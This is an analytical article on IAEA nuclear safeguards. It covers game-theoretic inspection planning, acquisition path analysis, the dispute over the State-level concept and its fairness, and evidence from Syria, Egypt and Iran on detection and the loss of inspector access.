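The state now does better by complying, and the IAEA needs only one check to achieve this. If a check had only an 80 per cent chance of success, choosing one path at random would no longer be enough. The IAEA would have to check the first path at least 62.5 per cent of the time and the second at least 41.7 per cent, which adds up to more than 100 per cent.

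A 60–40 plan and a complying state form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the full method, the state can comply or follow any of its paths, and the IAEA can choose any combination of technical objectives that its resources allow. Software calculates an equilibrium for the whole game.

The researchers turn the result into an effectiveness score. They set c, the IAEA's loss from a missed violation, at 1, and add the IAEA's expected payoff at equilibrium to 100 per cent. The score is 0 if the state cheats with no risk of detection, and 100 per cent if it complies and there are no false alarms.

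This score can differ widely from the chance of detection. Suppose the state has only one path, with d = b = 1, and the IAEA loses 0.5 when it detects a violation. If the chance of detection is 49 per cent, the state cheats and the score is 24.5 per cent. At 51 per cent, the state complies and the score jumps to 100 per cent. A planner who saw only the score of 100 per cent wouldn't know that a very small error in the estimate could reverse the result.

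### Searching for the cheapest sufficient plan

To keep costs down, the software starts with a low spending limit and calculates the equilibrium using only the plans within it. If the state still cheats in that equilibrium, the software raises the limit and recalculates. It stops when the state complies or the IAEA is already doing everything it can.

In a 2014 paper in the bulletin of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research, the researchers tested this search on two imaginary states. Both had advanced fuel cycles but no declared reprocessing, and they differed only slightly in technical capability. The researchers based the costs on the IAEA's implementation report for 2011.

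| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Additional protocol and broader conclusion | Yes | No |
| Acquisition paths | 1,041 | 814 |
| Inspection activities the IAEA can combine | 16 | 18 |
| Assumed detection of hidden processing | 95% | 20% |
| Cost of all the activities | €5.9 million | €6.6 million |
| Spending limit at which the state complies | €800,000 | None |

For State A, the software raised the limit in steps of €100,000. At €800,000 the equilibrium was a random choice among seven inspection plans, with probabilities from 2 to 32 per cent and an average cost of about €735,000. Five of the plans included a check on fuel containing weapons-usable material, but only one included a search for hidden processing. The researchers compared the €800,000 with actual spending of €5.7 million and concluded that a significant gain in efficiency should be possible.

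The €800,000 saving depends on the assumed 95 per cent detection probability. That figure comes from the IAEA's broader conclusion and allows a 5 per cent chance that the conclusion is wrong. But the chance that a conclusion is wrong differs from the chance of missing a violation. Imagine 100 states with a broader conclusion, one of which has a hidden plant. If the IAEA could never detect hidden plants, its conclusion would still be correct for 99 of them, but its detection probability would be zero. The saving is therefore weak evidence that the IAEA could safely cut its inspections.

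State B still chose a path to highly enriched uranium, mainly through hidden facilities, even when the IAEA carried out every available activity. The researchers attribute this to the low chance of detecting undeclared processing without an additional protocol, which they assumed to be 20 per cent. Deterrence also depends on b, which represents how much the state would lose if caught. If a path has a value of 0.5 and three hidden steps, each with a 20 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting the path is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. This would deter a state with b = 1, which requires 33 per cent, but not one with b = 1/9, which requires 82 per cent.

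In *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2016), Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues then applied the model to a real country, Iran, using public information and the text of the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme. They found the model useful and suggested improvements. Their work shows that analysts can find inputs for a real country, but not whether the recommended inspections would deter Iran, because nobody can observe how its government would have behaved under a different plan.

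### Putting a number on hidden plants

The chance of detecting undeclared facilities is the hardest input to estimate, and the results of the 2015 test case depended heavily on it. Listner and colleagues argue that the IAEA should try to estimate it anyway, because otherwise the agency has no clear way to justify what it spends looking for hidden plants compared with inspections of declared facilities, whose effectiveness it can measure. They offer the four methods in the previous section only as a starting point for discussion, and trying them with numbers shows that much is still missing.

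**Analogy** means taking the detection rate from declared facilities and scaling it by the share of the measures that the IAEA uses. A full set of measures is fairly well defined at a declared plant, but not in a search of a whole country, where an analyst can always order another satellite image. The proportional scaling is also doubtful, because the first few searches will probably find the most obvious signs.

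Under the **Bayesian approach**, the IAEA raises an alarm if the updated probability of a hidden plant passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent and there is one indicator, which appears in 60 per cent of states with a hidden reprocessing plant and 5 per cent of states without one.

| Starting probability | After the indicator appears | Alarm? | Chance of missing a real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
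| 1% | about 11% | No | 100% |
| 10% | about 57% | Yes | 40% |

Both rows use the same evidence, but whether the IAEA could ever detect the plant depends on the starting probability, which the researchers have no good basis for choosing.

**The frequency of past cases** gives an estimate that doesn't need a starting probability, and analysts can estimate the false-alarm rate the same way from states that complied. But there are very few violations to count. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, discusses the four most prominent recent cases and finds little evidence that the agency has prevented diversion in time. With so few cases, one discovery can change the estimate a lot. If the IAEA had missed one violation out of four, the estimate would be 25 per cent, and finding one more missed case would raise it to 40 per cent. Past cases also reflect the methods used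 at the time. Iraq's programme went undetected before the IAEA used environmental sampling or satellite images, so it may be a poor guide to what the agency would miss today.

The fourth approach is based on **errors in the information process**. As calculated earlier, a 10 per cent chance of error at each of the five stages means that the IAEA misses the activity 41 per cent of the time. This result depends heavily on the error rate, since the IAEA would miss the activity 23 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent chance of error at each stage and 56 per cent of the time with a 15 per cent chance. For a one-step path with d = b = 1, the state would comply at the 5 per cent error rate and cheat at the 15 per cent rate.

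Listner and colleagues use the same formula for false alarms. If each stage also has a 10 per cent chance of producing one, the overall false-alarm rate is 41 per cent. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 0.5, the detection probability needed for deterrence on this path rises from 50 to about 60 per cent, just above the 59 per cent that the IAEA achieves. The calculation probably overstates the false-alarm rate, since an analyst at a later stage can catch an earlier mistake and drop the accusation. But it shows that a search that produces many false alarms can weaken deterrence even if it finds most of the hidden plants.

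### What the calculation is good for

A formal method makes disagreements easier to locate. When an evaluation group writes that a path is "adequately covered", a critic has to guess what the group assumed. With the Jülich method, the critic can change a grade they dispute, say from 2 to 1, and run the program again. Two analysts with the same inputs should get the same list of paths, and neither can leave out a path on the map because it seems unlikely. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to other arms control and disarmament treaties.

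Reproducible results can still be wrong, and these depend on inputs that come mostly from expert opinion. The researchers acknowledge that their parameters affect the outcome in complex ways, and they describe the software as an aid for analysts. They also suggest a looser version, in which the formula sets a target for each path and analysts choose the technical objectives. This would let analysts give a path more attention if new evidence pointed to it, but different groups might then produce different plans.

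The assumption that a state compares expected payoffs and picks the largest is harder to fix. A real government may want a weapon because it fears an invasion, in which case sanctions might not deter it. It may also be divided, with a military programme that the foreign ministry knows nothing about. To choose b for a real country, someone has to judge how much its leaders would mind getting caught, which is very close to judging their intentions. The IAEA leaves intentions out of path analysis.

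Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection that the government believes it faces. The IAEA keeps its State-level approaches internal, so a government has to guess. A government that thinks the chance is 30 per cent when it is really 80 may cheat even though the model predicts that it will comply.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) describes a different model with a similar sensitivity. Ward and Schneider simulated violations at a centrifuge enrichment plant to calculate detection probabilities for each pair of strategies, which gives these probabilities a firmer basis than expert opinion. But they still had to choose how much the state values the quantity and quality of the material it obtains, and the best inspection strategy changed with that choice.

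Running such a model many times is therefore more sensible than trusting one answer. A planner could vary b from 1/9 to 1, and the chance of detecting hidden plants from 20 to 95 per cent. If a check on fresh highly enriched fuel appears in nearly every cheapest plan, the planner has a good reason to keep it. If the search for hidden plants drops out of the cheapest plan only when its assumed success rate reaches 95 per cent, the IAEA would need strong evidence for that figure before cutting the search.

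## Treating countries differently without discriminating between them

When the IAEA plans inspections around each country's acquisition paths, it can inspect two similar facilities differently. For example, two countries may run the same type of power reactor on low-enriched uranium. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the IAEA can cut its inspections of one country's reactor from four a year to one if it is satisfied that the country has no hidden reprocessing plant. The other country still gets four, and its government may reasonably ask why.

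The IAEA may be applying the same standard to two countries even when it treats them differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting one path, on which a state diverts spent fuel and reprocesses it in a hidden plant. Each visit to the reactor independently has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the diversion. Country A has an additional protocol and country B does not, so the IAEA is more likely to find a hidden plant in A.

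| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the hidden plant | 60% | 20% |
| Visits to the reactor each year | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of detecting the diversion | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of detecting the path | 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80% | 1 − (0.8 × 0.25) = 80% |

If B also got only one visit, the chance of detecting the path there would fall to 60 per cent, so the same number of inspections would give different chances of detection in the two countries.

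Country B could still object. The IAEA has no good way to measure the 60 and 20 per cent, so its proof of equal treatment depends on its least reliable figures. B also gets an extra inspection for not having an additional protocol, even though these protocols are voluntary and B has broken no rule.

The model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements requires the IAEA to consider a country's fuel cycle and the effectiveness of its accounting system when deciding how much to inspect, so these agreements have never guaranteed equal inspections. The disagreement is about which other differences should count and who should decide.

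### The six State-specific factors

The IAEA uses the term "State-specific factors" for the characteristics that may affect a country's plan. In its 2014 document, the IAEA lists six and calls the list exhaustive. The examples in the table draw on that document, Mayhew's history, and the 2018 paper by Cooley and Moran.

| Factor | How it may change the plan |
|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's conclusion about the state | With a broader conclusion, the IAEA may accept a lower chance of detecting spent-fuel diversion, or a longer delay |
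| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | If the state could build a centrifuge plant, the IAEA may give higher priority to detecting production or import of uranium hexafluoride |
| Technical capabilities of the national or regional accounting system | If the authority has suitable measuring equipment, inspectors may share it after checking and calibrating it themselves |
| The IAEA's ability to use certain measures | If national law forbids remote monitoring, the IAEA has to use something else, such as more visits |
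| Cooperation between the state and the IAEA | If the state's reports are late or incomplete, inspectors may have to do more to meet the same objective |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | If power cuts often interrupt the cameras, the IAEA may choose other measures |

The sixth factor can matter a great deal even when nobody suspects the government of wrongdoing. Mayhew gives the example of Libya, which lost its broader conclusion in 2019 because inspectors could not reach every location under safeguards during the civil war.

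Cooperation is more contentious. Cooley and Moran argue that poor cooperation doesn't change the paths open to a state, so it should not change the objectives or their priorities, although it does change how much work the IAEA has to do to meet them. Poor cooperation may result from a lack of staff or technical knowledge, and the agency first tries to help the state improve, often through training. Cooley and Moran do not count the absence of an additional protocol as poor cooperation, because the protocol is voluntary.

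But cooperation can affect priorities indirectly. According to the same paper, some states with additional protocols lack a broader conclusion because the IAEA found important deficiencies in their cooperation. Without that conclusion, the agency has less reason to lower the priority of spent fuel.

Some governments thought the third factor would disadvantage developing countries, which are less likely to have an advanced accounting authority. Mayhew reports that one country feared it might lose its broader conclusion if the IAEA found its authority inadequate. The factors are not minimum requirements, and the IAEA offers help to weak authorities. But a weak authority means more work for the IAEA, so a poorer country may get more inspections for reasons unrelated to its ability to make weapons material.

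The benefit of a strong authority is also limited. The authority is usually part of the government that would be diverting the material, so the IAEA has to assume it would be complicit. Cooley and Moran describe savings in Europe from joint inspections, equipment and training, but say that the IAEA had not yet found a way to use national inspection records to save effort without losing effectiveness.

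### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

Russia had supported changes to safeguards since 1995, but at a Board meeting in June 2012 it objected that the State-level approach was discriminatory. That September, at the annual General Conference of all IAEA member states, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland joined Russia in asking for more information, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (2012).

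These governments had different concerns. Argentina and Brazil had no additional protocols and seemed to fear that the IAEA would use the concept to ask for information or access that only a protocol requires. Switzerland wanted to know the criteria and how the agency would evaluate information. Russia worried that intelligence from Western governments would influence the results, and argued that the Board should approve future changes. Iran opposed the approach altogether and wanted safeguards to return to nuclear accounting.

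The fear of political judgements had some basis. At a meeting of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2012, one European country proposed considering whether a state is a democracy. The proposal was dropped, but Russia asked the IAEA for a list of the factors it intended to use. Even supporters of reform had described it in ways that invited suspicion. The *NGSI Report*, a US government document from several years earlier, contrasted the old "non-discriminatory, checklist-based approach" with deeper analysis of particular states, especially uncooperative ones.

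The IAEA had used the term "State-level concept" since its report for 2004, but the argument over it didn't start until 2012. Mayhew points to poor communication. In 2010 the head of the safeguards department gave a speech that made the concept sound new, and the implementation report presented in 2012 described internal procedures on which the Secretariat had not consulted the Board. Between the speech and the report, the Board had found Syria in non-compliance, largely on the basis of US intelligence. The Carnegie analysis puts more weight on President Putin's tougher foreign policy and Russia's disagreements with the West over Iran.

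The objections can be politically motivated and still be valid. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, reports that Western observers found Russia's behaviour at a 2014 symposium too political for a technical meeting, but he says Russia's questions were good and the IAEA had to answer them.

The agency's first attempt, an 11-page report in August 2013, went badly. Mayhew was told that at the Board meeting, one senior official would say that the concept differed from integrated safeguards while another would say they were the same. The IAEA then held six technical meetings with member states and published the much longer 2014 document. The IAEA gave several assurances in it:

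- The concept would create no new rights or obligations, and would not change how the agency interpreted existing ones.
- It would not be a substitute for an additional protocol.
- The six factors would exclude political considerations, and path analysis would not judge a state's intentions.
- States with the same type of agreement would be subject to the same procedures.
- The aim was not to shift inspection effort from one group of states to another.

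According to Mayhew, some of the most vocal critics received this document well. The 2014 General Conference included the assurance about rights and obligations in its resolution.

The last assurance is hard to reconcile with one reason for the reform. Herman Nackaerts, then head of the safeguards department, said that the IAEA spent a lot of energy on states that showed no sign of cheating, while others "were able to slip under our radar". If the agency corrects this with a limited budget, some countries will get a smaller share of its effort and others a larger one. The agency can promise not to choose those countries by political group, but it cannot promise that the distribution will stay the same.

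### Whether the IAEA may check that a declaration is complete

Some critics also questioned whether the IAEA has the legal right to look for undeclared material in a country that has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This question is separate from how the agency divides its effort among countries. A government could accept that the IAEA has this right and still object to the six factors, or deny it and still accept different inspection frequencies at declared reactors.

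Rockwood bases the IAEA's right to check whether a state's declarations are complete on the agreement's reference to "all" nuclear material. Governments negotiating the model text in 1970 and 1971 rejected a proposal that inspections be "concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". Rockwood also cites decisions on South Africa and North Korea between 1991 and 1993, when member states asked the IAEA to make such checks. The Model Additional Protocol did not yet exist, so the right could not have come from it.

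Critics ask why anyone would need the protocol if the IAEA already had this authority. Rockwood answers that a comprehensive agreement gives the agency the authority but only a few tools for using it, such as special inspections. The protocol adds routine access to more places and information. Some critics accept that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared work but say it may not look for them, to which Rockwood replies that the agency is unlikely to find them without looking.

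Dan Joyner, an international lawyer, makes the opposing case in *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014). A safeguards agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and a state, so Joyner argues that the agency's own Board cannot settle what the agreement means. That would make the decisions of the early 1990s irrelevant.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a provision to be interpreted in its context, and under the clause about "all" material, safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Apart from special inspections, those terms set out procedures only for checking what the state has declared. Joyner concludes that the IAEA's "verification tools equal its authority". He also quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, the former director general, who wrote that for decades the IAEA was expected only to verify what states had declared.

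In a country without an additional protocol, the 2014 document provides for the IAEA to use the measures in the comprehensive agreement, evaluate information, ask the state for clarification and, if the state's information is inadequate, make a special inspection. Joyner reads Rockwood as claiming that the agency could demand access to any site in a country, as often as it liked, but Rockwood doesn't claim this. It would be absurd, because an additional protocol limits access and would therefore reduce the agency's powers.

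Both lawyers accept that a protocol gives inspectors much more access, so they disagree less on that point than their exchange suggests. On the harder question of whether the IAEA may search for signs of undeclared work before it has found any, Rockwood has the better argument. Analysts need no special access to read scientific journals or buy satellite images, and the proposal's rejection suggests that the drafters did not want to limit the IAEA to declared material. Joyner's reply does not address that proposal, though he notes in an earlier Arms Control Law post that the Vienna Convention gives drafting history only secondary status.

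The legal dispute matters most for countries without an additional protocol.

### A presumption of guilt?

Joyner also thinks the concept is unfair. In another Arms Control Law post, from 29 August 2013, he says acquisition path analysis reverses the presumption that states are innocent until there is evidence against them. In Arms Control Law's *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), he repeats his charge that the IAEA will pay less attention to "good states" and concentrate on "suspect states", chosen in a way that is open to political influence.

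The first charge also applies to the old system. The Safeguards Criteria were based on the assumption that any state might already have the hidden plants it needed, and Nackaerts criticised them for treating every state as a potential proliferator. Path analysis covers countries that hardly anyone suspects, just as an auditor checks the books of honest companies.

The second charge is stronger, because a broader conclusion does lead to lighter inspections. But the "good" group is large and open to new members. The EU told the Board in 2026 that 75 states had a broader conclusion and that another 63 with both agreements in force were being evaluated. A government can usually see what it has to do to join, although the IAEA decides when it has done enough.

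Joyner also doubts that any nuclear-weapon state would accept such scrutiny. This inequality exists because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only of non-nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA promises equal treatment among states with the same type of agreement, and Russia, which led the objections, doesn't have a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

### What "objective" can mean

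The IAEA describes its six factors as objective, even though Cooley and Moran found no meaningful way to quantify the general characteristics behind them.

Mayhew is more optimistic about cooperation, because the IAEA can record facts that others can check: when a report arrives, how long a state takes to answer a question and whether it issues a visa. Combining these facts into a score is harder, because somebody has to choose how much each one counts. For example, one country might send every report 20 days late but admit inspectors at once, while another reports on time but takes two months to issue a visa. Which one cooperates better depends on the weight given to each delay.

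The IAEA can plan inspections without answering that question. According to Cooley and Moran, the factors are meant to identify problems that affect safeguards, not to grade states. In the first country, inspectors may need longer on site because the accounts are out of date. In the second, the IAEA could send inspectors who already have visas. Each change addresses a specific problem, and another specialist can judge whether it is necessary.

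A change can be called "objective" in a limited but useful sense if others can check the facts behind it and the IAEA would make the same change for any other country with the same facts. A reviewer could test this by removing the country's name from the file and asking a second group to write the plan. The test would work less well if the country is easy to recognise from its facilities.

Experts would still have to judge whether a state's answer is technically credible, even though the date of the answer is a fact. The sixth factor is also broader than it first appears. Mayhew's examples include a state's history of being more transparent than its safeguards requirements demand. If such states get fewer inspections, a state that does exactly what its agreement requires will get more by comparison. Argentina and Brazil could see that as pressure to accept voluntary measures, even though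 the IAEA has imposed no new obligation.

People outside the IAEA may also see the factors as grades, whatever it intends. *State-level Concept Under Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement and Article II*, a 2023 article in *Strategic Analysis*, describes the concept as a way for the IAEA to judge a state's non-proliferation credentials.

### Whether standard procedures answer the complaint

Bytchkov and Cooley make a more constructive criticism in *IAEA Safeguards System*, a joint Russian-American paper from 2020. They call the IAEA's work on State-level approaches laudable and accept the idea of tailoring them, but worry that outsiders cannot tell whether the agency does this fairly. The results depend on each evaluation group's judgement of what a state can do, and the approaches are internal documents that even the state concerned cannot see. Nobody had independently assessed the approaches'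 effectiveness or efficiency.

Two of their four recommendations were technical: standard methods for assessing a state's capabilities and the time it would need, and a procedure for setting performance targets. The IAEA has since done much of this, with its model facility, standard processing times and common rules for covering paths.

The other two recommendations concerned openness. Bytchkov and Cooley wanted the IAEA to explain how it evaluates states and applies the factors. They also wanted it to report to member states, country by country, on its own performance and on how well each state had met its obligations. Standard procedures are not enough by themselves, because a government that gets four inspections while its neighbour gets one needs some evidence that the IAEA applied the same rules to both.

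Full publication would let a state planning to cheat look for the least protected path. The IAEA could instead publish its general rules without the targets for particular countries, or let a small group of cleared outside experts compare the plans. The second option would do more to show equal treatment, although governments would probably argue about who should be in the group.

The IAEA also began applying the revised procedure with the least controversial cases, states with an additional protocol and a broader conclusion. Consistency within that group does not show that the IAEA treats other states fairly. Fairness will be harder to show as it adapts the procedure for states without an additional protocol, where it has fewer ways to look for undeclared nuclear work and may have to inspect declared facilities more.

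Governments remain divided over the concept. In its 2026 statement, the EU supported it as a way to make safeguards more effective and efficient. In a statement to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia called State-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the IAEA submits a comprehensive report and the Board makes a decision. According to Mayhew, 131 states already had such approaches by the end of 2019, and they held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements.

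Russia's objection is partly about who has the authority to make the change. The Board "took note" of the 2013 report, a neutral phrase that does not mean approval. The Secretariat holds that the Board has delegated the implementation of safeguards agreements to the director general, so a technical change needs no vote. A vote in favour would settle the matter, but asking for one could reopen the whole argument. The Board set up a committee on safeguards in 2005, but after two years the committee had failed to agree on important policy issues.

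## Checking whether the method works

It is hard to test safeguards fairly by comparing the violations that inspectors caught in time with the ones they missed, because very few states cheat and nobody can count the violations that are still hidden. Deterrence is also hard to observe, because a government that drops the idea of a secret reactor for fear of inspectors has no reason to tell anyone.

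Even a long quiet period is weak evidence. Suppose one state per decade, on average, starts a hidden programme, and the IAEA would detect 80 per cent of such programmes. If the programmes start independently of one another, the chance that a decade passes without a discovery is

e^(−1 × 0.8) = about 45 per cent

If the IAEA would detect only 20 per cent of them, the chance of a decade without a discovery is about 82 per cent. Such a decade is therefore quite likely under a good system and very likely under a poor one.

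Supporters of the State-level method can claim that it treats countries more consistently than before, that it costs less, and that it detects more. Each claim needs its own evidence, because inspection plans could be uniform and cheap but still fail to detect violations.

### How far the method has spread

In 2014 the IAEA had state-level approaches for 53 states under integrated safeguards, and it finished updating them in 2016. By the end of 2019 it had approaches for 131 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements and for one nuclear-weapon state. The table breaks down the 131, using figures from Bytchkov and Cooley.

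| States with a comprehensive agreement, end of 2019 | Number | With an approach |
|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion | 69 | 67 |
| Additional protocol but no broader conclusion; small quantities protocol | 43 | 25 |
| Additional protocol but no broader conclusion; no small quantities protocol | 19 | 12 |
| No additional protocol; small quantities protocol | 34 | 27 |
| No additional protocol; no small quantities protocol | 10 | 0 |

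The ten states in the last row had more than minimal nuclear activities, and inspectors had less access there than in states with an additional protocol. The IAEA had not written an approach for any of them. Iran is one of the ten. Soldier of the Pen (2025), a blog that summarizes the IAEA's statement for 2024, still lists Iran among the states with no additional protocol in force.

According to the IAEA's 2025 report, the agency had applied the revised procedure to 30 states by the end of 2023 and to 45 by the middle of 2025, all with a broader conclusion. Nearly all the evidence on how the procedure performs therefore comes from the states that worry the IAEA least. The 45 are about three-fifths of the states with a broader conclusion. The agency added 15 in the last year of that period, and at the same pace it would need about two more years to cover the rest. It is still adapting the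 procedure for other states with comprehensive agreements, and will consider nuclear-weapon states and states with item-specific agreements after that.

### Is it more consistent?

In July 2018 the Secretariat reported to the Board, in GOV/2018/20, on its experience with State-level approaches under integrated safeguards and the lessons learned. The next year, citing the experience it had gained, it began the project that led to the revised procedure. The Agency spent four years trying to make its evaluation groups more consistent, which suggests it was not satisfied that they already agreed with one another.

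Bytchkov and Cooley cite a 2019 conference paper in which Massimo Aparo, who now heads the safeguards department, and Therese Renis acknowledged concerns about how evaluation groups worked and how thoroughly they reviewed and documented their findings. According to the same paper, the IAEA had recently changed its template for State evaluation reports, so that groups had to state whether the path analysis was still valid and how effectively the agency had carried out the planned measures.

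The revised procedure should almost automatically make the plans more alike, because every group uses the same processing times, path classes and coverage goals. The IAEA also reports that the results are reproducible, but gives no figures. "Reproducible" could mean that a group gets the same answer when it runs the software twice, which is easy to achieve. It would be more convincing if two groups worked separately from the same file and put most of the paths in the same classes. The agency could test this on a few countries and publish the rate of agreement without naming them.

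For now the IAEA is judging its own method, and it has an interest in a good result. It consulted informally with 25 members of the Board and other interested states about the revised procedure. But governments that cannot see the approaches can comment only on the procedure. Greater consistency is still the best supported of the three claims, because the procedure removes several known causes of disagreement.

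### Is it cheaper?

The IAEA says the revised procedure has had very little effect on the total number of field activities. For almost all of the 45 states, the expected average number per year stayed the same or fell. In a few it rose slightly because the agency needed more activities to meet its performance targets. Inspectors also shifted their attention within countries.

These are planned numbers, and the number of visits is only a rough measure of cost. One week-long visit may cost as much as two three-day visits. The count also leaves out analysts' work in Vienna, which may grow as the agency searches for undeclared activities. The IAEA's purchases of satellite images have grown sharply, although the agency has not said how much of that growth came from the new approaches.

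The actual totals don't settle the question either. Field verifications fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, which fits the agency's account, but these totals cover every country under safeguards. In the second half of 2025, inspectors also had no access to Iranian enrichment plants they had regularly visited.

Steady costs are also weak evidence that the reform succeeded, because the department had to stay within its existing resources, which partly determined the number of visits. The few increases are more informative. They suggest that the old plans for those countries fell short of the new standard, and that the agency was willing to pay for the difference.

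There is reasonably good evidence that the revised procedure does not require more visits than before in the countries where the IAEA has used it. It is unknown whether the procedure saves money overall. To show that the procedure is more efficient, the agency would also have to show that it can still detect violations at least as well as before. For hidden plants, this may be difficult because the agency's targets may measure only its effort rather than its chance of finding them.

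### Would it have found Syria's reactor?

In September 2007 Israel bombed an unfinished building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance* (Pescali, 2026) includes a photograph from August 2007 that shows a square industrial building among dirt roads and rocky ground. Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol, and it had not declared the building.

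According to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026), the Assad government obstructed the IAEA's investigation from 2008 and later cleared the site. The agency still judged in May 2011, using all the information available to it, that the building had very likely been a reactor (IAEA, 2025).

Finding the fuel took much longer. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three locations connected with the reactor. The samples contained uranium from human activity (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*, 2025). Assad fell at the end of that year, and in July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about another site. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material there (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

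The IAEA confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reports that 55 tonnes of this were fuel rods made in Syria, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the rest was scrap and waste. The total is roughly seven significant quantities, and the IAEA did not find it until almost nineteen years after the bombing.

Set out as an acquisition path, the programme looks like this:

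| Step | What the IAEA has confirmed | What might have revealed it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain natural uranium | About 73 tonnes of metal | Trade data, or a tip about a shipment |
| Make reactor fuel | Fuel rods and an undeclared fuel plant | Equipment purchases, or samples from the plant |
| Irradiate the fuel in a secret reactor | A gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction | Satellite images of the building and its cooling system, or purchases of graphite |
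| Separate the plutonium | No reprocessing plant among the facilities it says Syria should have declared | Purchases of hot-cell equipment |

Today's method would have put a secret reactor on Syria's map, because it keeps links for undeclared facilities on every country's map. But the map would not have shown where the reactor was. Inspectors also had no right to complementary access in Syria, so even a good guess about the fuel plant would have been hard to check.

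The estimate of timing would also have been weak. Liechtenstein reports that North Korea was believed to have built the reactor, and Pescali says that the question of Syria's North Korean suppliers is still unresolved. A group that looked only at Syria's own engineers and factories would probably have given the plutonium path a long completion time, and so a low priority. The IAEA considers technical assistance from abroad, but a secret supplier will not appear in its records.

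The agency deserves credit for its 2011 judgement. It combined different kinds of evidence to reach the right answer 15 years before inspectors could examine the uncovered cooling system. However, Israel had already drawn attention to the site before the agency made that judgement.

### What Egypt and Iran add

The IAEA did better in Egypt, where the first clue to the undeclared experiments came from published documents. The experiments involved so little material that checking declared stocks would probably not have uncovered them. But the Egyptian researchers had published the evidence under their own names, and a government with a weapons programme would probably stop its scientists from publishing such work.

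The IAEA used complementary access to sample the three undeclared locations in Iran while Iran was provisionally applying an additional protocol, which it stopped doing in 2021. Environmental sampling worked well, even though Iran had tried to sanitise the sites. But by the agency's account, the programme the sites belonged to had ended by the early 2000s, so the detection came many years late. Sampling after such a delay can still expose an old lie about a declaration, but it is far too slow to stop a country that needs two years to obtain material for a bomb.

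None of the three discoveries came from counting declared material at declared facilities. They therefore support the broader idea behind the State-level concept, that the IAEA should evaluate everything it knows about a country and look beyond the places on its inspection list. They offer much less support for acquisition path analysis itself. Reading journals, buying satellite images and swabbing walls are all useful without a ranked list of paths, and there is no public evidence that such a list led inspectors to the site in any of the three cases.

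A fairer historical test would give evaluation groups only what the IAEA knew about Syria in 2006, with the country's name removed, and ask them to plan the next year's work. If most groups ordered images of the right region, that would be evidence for the method. Anyone in the safeguards department would probably recognise Syria, but the agency could reduce this problem by mixing in invented countries and simulated clues. Without such a test, the claim that the revised procedure detects more rests on the reasonable argument that planning around whole paths reveals gaps that planning from a list of facilities would miss.

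### When inspectors lose access

The IAEA can use path analysis to identify where it most needs to look, but the analysis doesn't give inspectors access. In mid-2025, 45 states with comprehensive agreements had no additional protocol. Thirteen states still had the original small quantities protocol, under which the agency has no right to carry out inspections.

Inspectors can also lose access in a country they know well. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond Access* (2026) argues that the real test of safeguards comes when inspectors cannot reach a site, equipment stops sending data or required records stop arriving. Iran has been a severe test of this kind since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025.

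The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks. If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency has since lost continuity of knowledge, its term for an unbroken record of where material is, kept through seals, cameras and inspections. Under the old timeliness goals, inspectors would have verified this kind of material every month. Murphy reported in September 2026 that the IAEA had made no progress, and by then inspectors had not seen the material for more than fourteen months.

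An invented example shows how much one missing check can matter. Suppose Iran could take enriched uranium from a declared store, enrich it further in a hidden plant and convert it to metal. The IAEA has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the first step, 20 per cent for the second and 10 per cent for the third. If the steps are independent, it would detect the path

1 − (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = about 93 per cent

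of the time. If inspectors cannot visit the store, and nothing else tells the agency that the uranium has moved, this falls to

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28 per cent

Analysts in Vienna would have to become far better at finding hidden plants to make up the difference.

Access elsewhere in the country helps only a little, because the number of visits can recover while the most sensitive material stays out of reach. Inspections resumed at the Bushehr power plant at the end of August 2025 (IAEA, 2026). By November, the IAEA (2025) told its Board, inspectors had worked at many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit. At a UN Security Council meeting in October 2026, the director general was still urging Iran to grant access (nuclear-news, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By then, a second war had damaged more nuclear facilities.

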